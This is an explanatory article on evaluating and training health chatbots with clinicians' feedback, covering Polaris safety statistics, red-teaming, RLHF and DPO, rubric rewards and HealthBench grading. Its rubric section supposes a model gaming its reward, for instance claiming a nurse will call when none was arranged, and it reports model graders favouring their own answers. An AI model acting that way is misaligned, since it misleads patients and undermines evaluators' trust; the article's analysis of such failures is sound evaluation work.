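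So the company may have gone back and counted a larger set of calls, but a larger sample doesn't explain the change by itself. At the 2026 rate, the original 3,490 calls should have contained about eleven severe errors. The raters reported two, and a gap that size is unlikely to be luck. Perhaps later callers tried harder cases, the internal nurses and physicians judged errors more severely than the callers had, or "Polaris 1.0" now includes earlier software. Any of these would be a respectable reason, and the company deserves some credit for publishing the worse figures. But the worse figures also make the improvement in later versions look bigger, so readers need to know why they changed.

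Smaller details also changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 paper reports 306,965 calls and 6,527 clinicians for what appears to be the same study, 73 fewer calls and 293 more clinicians than in 2025. The number of physicians fell from 265 to 233. The final version's rate was 99.38% in 2025, but the 2026 paper gives 99.38% for Polaris 3.0 and 99.58% for "the final version". Differences this small could come from cleaning the data.

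The comparison with people is a bigger problem. The "Human Clinicians" figures in the 2026 paper are identical to those for human nurses in 2024, so they come from calls that 60 nurses rated two years earlier. The company appears to have revised the scores for Polaris 1.0 but not the human scores next to them. The row for Polaris 4.0, with 99.90% correct advice, covers all connected calls, while the human row covers role-played ones. The calls and the way errors were counted both differed, so the table can't establish Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that Polaris 4.0 surpasses average human clinicians on equivalent tasks, although that conclusion may be true.

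Hippocratic AI does not seem to have explained the revised figures publicly or replied to named critics. The three-tier study came out in March 2025 as a preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, and no journal version appears to have followed. The closest thing to a reply is the list of questions and answers in the company's *Built For Trust*, which does not explain the discrepancies. In response to a question about whether its system is safe for real patients, the company cites more than 7,500 clinicians and 725,000 test calls, along with escalation to nurses and limits on what its agents do.

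### What no severe errors can show

Mukherjee and colleagues report a severe-harm rate of 0.00% for the final version in the three-tier study and call this "complete elimination of severe harm risk". A finite number of test calls can show only that the risk is below a certain level, not that it is zero. That level is easy to calculate.

The paper gives the rate of correct advice as 99.58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.53% to 99.63%. An interval that narrow, 0.05 percentage points each way, implies about 65,000 calls.

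If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of getting through n calls without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one severe error. For 65,000 calls, 3/n is about one in 21,700.

The company reports more than 10 million real patient calls. At the upper limit of one severe error in 21,700 calls, 10 million calls would include about 460 severe errors. The test can't show where the true number falls between zero and 460.

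The calculation also assumes that callers flagged every severe error. If they flagged only half, the limit doubles to about 920. But the clinicians playing patients were supposed to make their calls complicated, and many real calls are about parking or appointment times, so the rate of severe errors per real call could be well below the rate in testing.

The same reasoning applies to the human nurses, who made no severe errors in 2024. If each of the 60 raters had called them ten times, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as one in 200 calls by the rule of three. This is higher than even the revised rate for Polaris 1.0, so these data can't establish whether the nurses were safer than the first version.

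Bringing the limit down to one in a million would take three million test calls without a severe error. The company has made 725,000 across all its versions, but it can't add them together, because a new main model might make mistakes that the old one didn't. Ordinary test calls are good for finding common errors, but to find rare ones, developers do better to seek out situations in which a severe error is possible.

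Hippocratic AI now does some of this. *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* describes a test of escalation using 3,400 transcripts of patient calls. Three nurses labelled each transcript independently, and a senior clinician decided the cases where they disagreed. This avoids the problem with flags, because the nurses read every transcript. Polaris 5.0 was right 99.75% of the time (interval 99.54% to 99.87%), which means it made about eight errors.

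How reassuring that is depends on what the errors were and how many transcripts contained an emergency. If 340 transcripts contained an emergency and all eight errors were missed emergencies, the system would have missed about one emergency in 43. If all eight were unnecessary transfers to a nurse, the result would be excellent. A developer should report the two kinds of error separately, since sending a healthy patient to a nurse wastes ten minutes, while missing a stroke can be fatal.

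Hippocratic AI's product page, *Polaris 5.0*, lists an escalation score of 95.56% for Polaris 4.0, an error rate of 4.44%. In the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues report an error rate of 0.07% for Polaris 4.0's escalation specialist. The difference may be partly because the benchmark has harder calls. It may also be because only the main model of Polaris 4.0 was tested on the benchmark, without its specialists, while Polaris 5.0 was tested both with and without them. If the 95.56% comes from that test, some of the apparent improvement between versions comes from switching the specialists on.

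### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. Callers in the three-tier review could do this if they chose, but in a structured red-team test, the testers list the kinds of failure in advance and write scenarios for each.

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how clinicians can test models in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. They work at John Snow Labs, which sells language models for healthcare. Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios in nine categories, including medical errors, privacy, bias and ethics, and the researchers randomly picked 690. Many scenarios had a complication, such as a missing fact, a contradiction, or a change in the patient's race or sex that shouldn't affect the advice. Eleven models answered all 690. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 on a rubric with seven dimensions,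 and clinicians checked about 10% of them, including all the high-risk ones.

Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984, and most were above 0.9, but several models with high averages scored zero on at least one scenario. Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest average, 0.973, but its lowest score was 0.00. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older model, averaged only 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. The choice between these two models therefore depends on whether you compare their average scores or their lowest scores.

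Feier and colleagues argue that a model's worst answers matter more for patients than its average. I think they are right in principle, but the lowest of 690 scores is an unreliable way to rank models.

 

The score rests on a single reply, which the model might not give again, and a zero could reflect an odd refusal or a quirk of the grader. Developers would do better to rerun the lowest-scoring scenarios many times to see how often the failure recurs.

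The clinicians who checked GPT-5's marking found that it scored some dangerous answers too highly. They mostly corrected its marks in cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions, where the model being tested had replied sympathetically but left out a necessary safety step. This is a serious problem for developers who hope to replace nurses with an automated grader, because accurate grading matters most in these cases.

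Red-teaming finds failures more efficiently than ordinary test calls, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will happen, because nobody knows how often real patients will say the things in the scenarios. Developers therefore also need realistic calls to estimate how common the dangerous situations are.

### Grading every line

Clinicians can also check everything a model produces, whether or not anyone has complained about it. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, for notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of doctors' appointments. Most of the researchers work at Tortus AI, which sells software that writes such notes.

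In one study, researchers took 25 transcripts of mock primary-care consultations and generated a note from each in 18 different ways, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note. They looked for hallucinations, meaning sentences that nothing in the transcript supported, and omissions, meaning relevant facts in the transcript that the note left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience decided.

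The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%), 84 of them major. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. The percentages look small because they are per sentence. The rates per note matter more to a doctor who signs twenty notes a day. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes and about two major omissions for every three.

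Several of the 18 methods were failed experiments, so the averages are worse than a finished product's would be. With one set of instructions, the 25 notes had 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. With better instructions, they had 1 and 10. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. That change sounds like an improvement, so without line-by-line grading they could easily have released that version.

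However, the researchers kept using the same 25 transcripts, so the best instructions may suit those transcripts better than new ones. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that human notes also contain at least one error and four omissions on average.

Line-by-line grading is too expensive for 307,000 phone calls, but a developer could apply it to a random sample. If clinicians graded 1,000 unflagged calls this way, they could estimate how many errors the callers miss, which is the biggest unknown in the three-tier review. Hippocratic AI already does something similar for paperwork. People recheck every field of the forms the system filled in for a random 2.5% of live calls.

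### Safety gates and reporting guidelines

After testing, someone has to decide whether the model is good enough to release. If they judge it by its average score, a model can make up for missing a heart attack by explaining insurance very well. A safety gate prevents this by setting a condition the model must meet, however well it does on everything else.

*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes release gates for voice systems. Before testing, the developer would state what the system is for, and clinicians would agree on which failures are critical. In a hypothetical example, a Somali-language system that calls patients after surgery does well on average but misses one warning sign, which could be enough to stop its release. The proposal covers everything from what the patient says to what the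 patient understands and does, so a misheard symptom counts as a failure even if the model's reasoning was perfect. Hussein describes the scheme as an untested concept and sets no universal thresholds.

It follows from the rule of three that a gate allowing no critical failures is easiest to pass with a small test. A system that misses one emergency in 200 has about a 78% chance of getting through 50 emergency calls without missing any, but with 1,000 calls its chance is below 1%. A gate therefore needs a minimum number of attempts as well as a maximum number of failures. It also shouldn't require perfection on a very large test, since human nurses would fail that too. A reasonable gate might be that the system misses no more emergencies than nurses do on the same calls, with enough calls to make the comparison reliable.

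In 2023, Hippocratic AI promised to wait for working professionals' agreement before launching. This would have been a stronger safeguard if the company had decided in advance which errors would rule out a launch.

Outsiders can judge developers' tests only if developers disclose enough about them. Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD-LLM and CHART set out what researchers should disclose.

These guidelines don't set a safety standard, so researchers could follow them fully while reporting on a bad model. They are useful because the details that studies leave out are often important. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only two tested the model on external data and only one analysed the risks to patients. In Hippocratic AI's case, most of the confusion would clear up if readers knew how many calls each version received,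 who decided the severity of each error, and how many unflagged calls anyone went back to check.

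## How is clinicians' feedback used in training?

When a nurse marks a model's reply as poor, the developer can use that judgement to train the model as well as to score it. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, clinicians write good replies and the developer trains the model to imitate them. But writing replies is slow, and a nurse can usually compare several in the time it takes to write one. Imitation also doesn't identify which of its own habits the model should drop. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps with both problems because it uses comparisons between replies the model has already written.

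### From comparisons to a reward

Mukherjee and colleagues' 2024 paper on Polaris uses a patient's remark that her shoes no longer fit as an example of what a voice agent must be able to interpret. If she has heart failure, tight shoes may mean swollen ankles, which may mean that she is retaining fluid and her heart failure is getting worse. Suppose one reply asks about swelling and recent weight gain, and another sympathises and suggests wider shoes. If a nurse picks the first, the two replies become a preference pair.

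To learn from thousands of such pairs, the developer needs to turn them into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score, or reward, r. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

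Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%.

Nobody can observe these rewards, so the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to estimate them. It reads the conversation so far, x, and a reply, y, and outputs a number, r(x, y). Training adjusts it to minimise this loss:

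loss = −average of log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The average covers all the preference pairs. If the reward model scores the preferred reply two points above the rejected one, that pair adds 0.13 to the total before averaging. If it scores the rejected reply two points higher instead, the pair adds 2.13, and the wider the margin of the mistake, the more the pair adds.

The developer then tunes the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the tuned model writes reply y, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the model would have written it before this stage. Training maximises:

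average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

This average covers replies that the tuned model itself writes. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a reply is ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.23.

Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies like the ones raters saw. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to give strange replies that the reward model overrates, such as ones that apologise in every sentence. The penalty also helps preserve what the language model learned earlier. However, it discourages good changes as well as bad ones, which makes a dangerous habit in the starting model harder to remove.

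Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact best solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

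Z(x) is the same for both replies in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

DPO uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward model, so the developer can train the language model directly on the pairs of replies. It is simpler and takes less computation, which makes it popular with small research groups. But standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of replies, while a reward model can also score the new replies the language model writes as training changes it.

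### How nurses ranked Polaris's replies

RLHF was the last of three stages in tuning the main Polaris model. In the earlier stages, nurses held practice calls with actors playing patients and marked the places in the transcripts where a specialist model should step in. Once an early version of the system could play the nurse, nurses reviewed its replies and rewrote the poor ones. The 2024 paper lists goals for each stage. Those for RLHF include bedside manner, avoiding made-up facts and following complicated care protocols, but not medical knowledge, which the model was supposed to have by then.

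Mukherjee and colleagues collected the rankings from the same pool of nurses. Each nurse saw the patient's background, the conversation so far, any instructions from the specialist models and several possible replies. The nurse ranked the replies first on medical safety and accuracy, then on empathy, bedside manner, how well they educated the patient and other conversational qualities. If no reply was acceptable, the nurse wrote an ideal one, which also had to follow the specialist models' instructions.

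In the example of the woman whose shoes don't fit, the model might offer replies A, B and C. If all three are acceptable and the nurse ranks them in that order, the company gets three preference pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. Ranking is efficient because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of replies, so five acceptable replies would give ten pairs.

Now suppose that none of the three is acceptable, so the nurse writes a better reply, R. This also gives three pairs: R over A, R over B and R over C. The company excludes any pair in which the preferred reply was unacceptable, so it doesn't use A over B, even if A was clearly less bad. If only A is acceptable, two pairs remain, A over B and A over C.

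The exclusion is sensible because training on a pair of bad replies could make the less bad one more likely, even if it recommends a dangerous dose. But the company also loses information about severity. A pair in which the nurse rewrote a clumsy sentence can look the same in the training data as one in which the nurse corrected a fatal dose.

Ranking safety first also doesn't ensure that most of the training is about safety. When two replies are equally safe, the nurse ranks them on manner. If every reply is medically sound in 90 sets out of 100, manner decides the order in those 90, and a reward model could get most pairs right by recognising warmth. A developer can correct for this by including more conversations where something dangerous comes up. Hippocratic AI may have done so, since it told its patient actors to report wrong doses and confusing lab results.

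The paper's section on RLHF omits the number of preference pairs, how often two nurses agreed on a ranking, and whether the company trained a reward model or used DPO. Most importantly, it doesn't compare Polaris with and without this stage. Hippocratic AI named RLHF as one of its three grounds in 2023, but without that comparison, Polaris's test results can't show how much the nurses' rankings contributed to its safety, if at all.

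### A before-and-after study of empathy

Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, published scores from before and after preference training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on three small, freely available models to improve their answers to people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. They trained the models on 1,000 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and tested them on 500 other questions.

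| Model | Empathy (0 to 1) | Factual correctness (0 to 1) | Reading level (US school grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 → 0.725 | 0.730 → 0.782 | 12.7 → 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.522 → 0.720 | 0.522 → 0.720 | 10.4 → 9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.707 → 0.756 | 0.706 → 0.755 | 11.9 → 9.3 |

Every score in the table improved, and the answers became easier to read. But no clinician or carer took part in the training or scoring. A language model wrote both answers to each training question, and another program scored the results for empathy. The researchers instructed the model to write the rejected answers in a "rude, cold tone", with complex terminology, prescriptions for medicines or supplements, and a length of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For the preferred answers, they asked for a friendly tone, simple words, no prescriptions and a length of 100 tokens.

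These pairs are far easier than the ones a nurse has to judge, where more often both replies are polite but one has missed something. The two answers in each of these pairs differ in four ways at once, so a model could match many of the preferences just by learning to be brief.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. DeepSeek's empathy scores are identical to its correctness scores, both before and after training, and Mistral's differ by only 0.001. Someone may have copied a column by mistake, or the automated judge may barely distinguish empathy from correctness. Llama's empathy score rises from 0.71 to 0.83 in the paper's text but by much less in its table. Umucu and colleagues also print a training objective that is not the standard DPO loss. The study suggests that preference training can change a model's tone with few resources, but it provides no evidence about the value of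 clinicians' feedback.

### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI collects clinicians' feedback on a much larger scale. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that over two years more than 260 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, gave feedback on model outputs more than 600,000 times, an average of about 2,300 times each. The company says this work shaped how urgently ChatGPT tells people to see a clinician and how it explains things clearly without oversimplifying. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that the total had passed 700,000 by the time the company launched a version for doctors.

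These numbers measure how much work the physicians did, but not how it was used. A physician's opinion of a reply could become a preference pair, lead someone to write a better reply, or go into a spreadsheet for a manager to read. In July 2026, OpenAI said it used "dedicated training" for health conversations and that its models had improved in areas such as asking for missing context, but it didn't describe the training method.

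OpenAI has given more detail about its work on mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, some rated the safety of replies from different models, and others analysed replies or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide or emotional dependence on the chatbot, and used them to train and test the model.

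Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 replies from an updated GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI had picked conversations in which models were likely to fail, so these figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

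Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Two people who each called half the replies desirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

Agreement of 71% to 77% allows a rough estimate of how many training labels are wrong. If each reply really is desirable or undesirable, and all the clinicians are equally good at telling which and make mistakes independently, then each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time. Roughly one label in seven is therefore wrong. Taking the majority view of three clinicians would reduce that to about one in sixteen, but would require three times as many ratings.

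Many disagreements between clinicians reflect differences in judgment rather than mistakes. One psychiatrist may want the model to give a crisis line number as soon as someone mentions despair, while another may think this ends the conversation too early. RLHF handles such disagreements badly because it can train the model to side with the majority almost always. Suppose 75% of clinicians prefer reply A and 25% prefer reply B. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then log 3 higher, or about 1.1 points. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, the best solution to the training objective makes A 3¹⁰ times as likely as B, or about 59,000 times. Real training stops well short of this solution, but it pushes in the same direction.

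Sometimes it is better to ask clinicians to help set a policy than to rate replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with danger that emerges slowly or across several conversations. For example, a question about medicines may look harmless on its own, even if the same person talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI therefore has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long the model should use it, which they couldn't have done by rating only the latest reply.

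In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe replies across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a little worrying because a false statement in a summary could affect how the model responds to someone in later conversations. OpenAI doesn't report how often the clinicians agreed with each other on this project.

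### Rubrics as rewards

A preference pair records which reply a clinician preferred but not why, whereas a rubric shows the reasons by scoring each criterion separately. Clinicians can write rubrics for grading a finished model, as OpenAI's physicians did for its HealthBench benchmark. A developer can also use the rubric score as the reward in training.

To do this, the developer has the model write several replies to the same question. A model grader, which is another language model, decides which criteria each reply meets. The reward is then:

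reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of all the positive weights)

Training makes the replies that score above the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

For the woman with tight shoes, a nurse might give a reply 5 points for asking about breathlessness, 3 for asking about weight gain, 4 for arranging a call from a nurse that day and 2 for plain language. The nurse might take off 5 points if the reply tells her to change her diuretic dose herself. A kind, plainly worded reply that only suggests wider shoes scores 2 out of 14, or 0.14. One that asks both questions in plain language scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71.

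*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, developed this method for medicine and science. The Chinese company Baichuan used a version of it to train its medical model, Baichuan-M2, on simulated patients while another program produced the criteria. In both projects language models wrote rubrics, because training needs far more of them than clinicians could write. Clinicians therefore influence the training less directly than the word "rubric" may suggest. OpenAI's July announcement describes physicians' rubrics as a way to measure progress and doesn't mention using them as rewards.

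A rubric can catch omissions that a ranking may miss. If none of the model's replies includes a question about breathlessness, a nurse who is ranking them may not notice, but every reply will lose marks under a rubric that requires the question.

The model might learn to satisfy the rubric without helping the patient. For example, it might end every reply with a list of warning signs to get credit for mentioning breathlessness, weight gain and chest pain, but someone listening on the phone will probably forget most of the list. A good nurse would ask one question and use the answer to decide what to ask next. The model might also learn to say that a nurse will call today, which earns 4 points whether or not anyone has arranged the call.

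Weaknesses in the grader make this worse. In the John Snow Labs red-team test, for example, GPT-5 scored sympathetic replies too highly when they left out a safety step. Someone can correct that error in a test result, but if the same grader's scores were used as rewards in training, the model would learn to write more such replies.

Developers can reduce these problems by taking off points for needless length and alarm, and by checking the appointment system before giving credit for a promised call. They can also have clinicians read a sample of the highest-scoring replies, where any tricks are most likely to show up. None of this is foolproof, because the rubric still covers only what its writer thought of.

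### What clinicians can't see

All these methods reward replies that a clinician, or a program imitating one, rates highly. The clinician never finds out what the patient did. A reply that tells someone to go to hospital may get top marks even though the patient misunderstood it, had no way of getting there or was healthy.

Developers can get better feedback on administrative tasks. The 2026 Polaris paper by Mukherjee and colleagues lists confirmation that an appointment was booked as a useful signal from live calls, and a computer can check this almost immediately. Health outcomes arrive days or months later, if the developer learns of them at all, and they have many causes besides the call.

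Clinicians' approval of a tool also may not match patients' outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) describes two studies of AI tools for clinicians in Kenya. One found fewer errors in patients' records. The other, a later trial of a separate system, found no significant change in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. The results don't contradict each other, because the systems differed and a trial can miss a small benefit. But they are a good reason not to assume that reducing errors in records will improve patients' health.

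Patients' conversations with chatbots may fill part of the gap. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations that used connected medical records. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that ChatGPT can now train on them unless the patient switches this off. Such conversations could show what happened after the advice, for example when someone returns to say the pain got worse. They also show what patients liked to hear, and a model that learns from this may become sycophantic, agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy.

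Clinicians also pass on their own blind spots to the models they help train. Seugling describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. This seems especially likely if the clinicians who trained the chatbot have the same habits as the doctor using it, since the doctor and the chatbot would tend to miss the same things.

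The problem is harder to detect when the same people train and test a model. According to Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that many of the physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench. This overlap can inflate the results even if nobody cheats. If these physicians prefer more cautious replies than other doctors do, training will make the model more cautious, which will raise its score on their benchmark.

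OpenAI's mental health guides raise a similar concern, because a model should be expected to do best on the standard its developer used to teach it. On an automated test of compliance with the guides, bad replies in difficult mental health conversations fell from 73% for the previous GPT-5 to 8% for the updated one, a drop of 89%. Clinicians who read replies themselves found a drop of 39%, but they compared the updated model with GPT-4o, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

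At Hippocratic AI, the overlap extends to the labels. In the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues explain that clinicians' labels from test calls also help to train the programs that check Polaris's work. The company also uses clinicians' labels to train automated raters, which score every call for qualities such as empathy, clarity and adherence to policy. This is an efficient use of expensive labels, but if callers regularly overlook a certain error, the checking programs may learn to accept it and the automated raters to ignore it.

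To find such errors, a developer needs clinicians who took no part in the training. OpenAI's June comparison of physicians' replies with ChatGPT's had some independence, since no doctor marked their own work. An independent test of the training would also need judges who had never rated or corrected the model, and cases and criteria that the developer had not used to train it.

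## How are free-form health answers graded?

Doctors usually write a rubric once, and a model grader applies it to every answer. Multiple-choice questions can be marked with an answer key, but there are many good ways to answer a patient who asks about a swollen leg, and even more bad ones, so someone has to read each answer. Doctors are too slow and expensive to do this for every new model.

### HealthBench

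The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that a language model generated most of the conversations and OpenAI filtered them for realism before doctors wrote the rubrics. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply.

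The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. It carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. There is no partial credit on a criterion. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. Developers can also use this fraction as a reward in training. The benchmark score is the average across conversations.

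Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes that she fell and hit her head this morning. She now has a headache and wants to know which painkiller she can take. Warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely, so she should go to an emergency department. A doctor might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department now | +10 | no | yes |
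| Warns her not to take ibuprofen or aspirin | +8 | yes | yes |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives the maximum dose | +7 | yes | no |
| Asks about vomiting, confusion or drowsiness | +6 | yes | no |
| Explains in plain words why warfarin matters | +5 | yes | no |
| Asks when she last had her clotting tested | +4 | yes | no |
| Tells her she can safely stay at home | −8 | no | no |

Reply A earns 30 points out of 40, or 75%. Reply B earns 18, or 45%, although it might save her life. Even if reply A also included advice that she could safely stay at home, it would lose only 8 points and still score higher than reply B, with 55%. The doctor can't fix this by making the emergency criterion worth more, because 10 points is the maximum. Averaging scores over 5,000 conversations makes the problem even harder to see.

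OpenAI also published two smaller sets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and only 34 criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending people to emergency care. Several physicians validated these criteria. With so few of them, a model has fewer chances to make up for a missed emergency with good advice about medication. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because leading models did badly on them.

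An average also doesn't show how much a model's replies vary. Evaluators can check this by asking the model the same question several times and counting only its worst reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Those models are old now, but the check is still worth running because a patient usually gets only one reply.

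### Can a model do the marking?

HealthBench's standard grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It is given the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this method to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The study graded 3,474 overviews against a total of 41,180 criteria, which would take a doctor almost 700 hours at a minute per criterion.

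To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark 29,511 replies against the consensus criteria, with about two physicians per reply. It then measured agreement with a statistic called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician shared, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

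Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A perfect grader would score 1, and a coin toss would score 0.5 at best. OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample of 3,000.

A model grader can agree with doctors about as often as they agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical models, compared each physician's marks with those of the other physicians who had read the same reply. The physicians scored 0.672 for agreement, and Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that anyone can download, scored 0.698.

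The check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which is an important gap because doctors wrote 85% of the criteria in the AI Overviews study for individual conversations. GPT-4.1 may mark these better than the consensus criteria, since it is easy to see whether a reply gives a maximum dose, or it may mark them worse, and the agreement figure can't be used to determine which.

Physicians' marks are also an unreliable standard to compare a grader with. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the choice of physician and criterion left 81.8% of the variation in marks unexplained. Some of that must reflect real differences between replies. But no physician marked the same reply twice, so nobody knows how often a physician would mark the same reply differently a second time.

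Changing the grader can change the scores a lot. *MeditronFO* used a different grader from OpenAI's and compared the results for one model that both had tested. The model's score on HealthBench Consensus was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published. But on the full benchmark and the Hard set, the model scored higher with little reasoning than it had with a lot of reasoning in OpenAI's test. Subtracting a fixed number therefore can't correct for the change of grader, and *MeditronFO* doesn't compare its scores with published ones.

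There is also the question of whether a grader favours its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from clinicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For every answer they calculated:

bias = (average rank from the other seven models) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

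If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, its bias is +2. Writing good answers doesn't make a model look biased, because every judge ranks the same text. The bias averaged +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a rubric. Telling them who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about a tenth of a place.

This bias is a reason to be careful when GPT-4.1 compares OpenAI's models with a competitor's. However, ranking eight answers leaves more room for subjective judgment than checking whether a reply mentions ibuprofen. GPT-4.1 is also grading other models rather than itself, though it may share some tendencies with newer OpenAI models. The bias matters less when OpenAI compares its own models with each other, as it mostly does in its system cards.

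### Why OpenAI adjusts for length

A system card is a report on a model's safety that a developer publishes at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores adjusted for the length of the replies, with the unadjusted scores in brackets:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
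| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, which would otherwise reward habits such as listing every possible warning sign. A reply of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. On HealthBench, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and gains 2.99 for every 500 below it. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 1,760 characters, so its score rose by 2.99 × 240/500, or 1.4 points.

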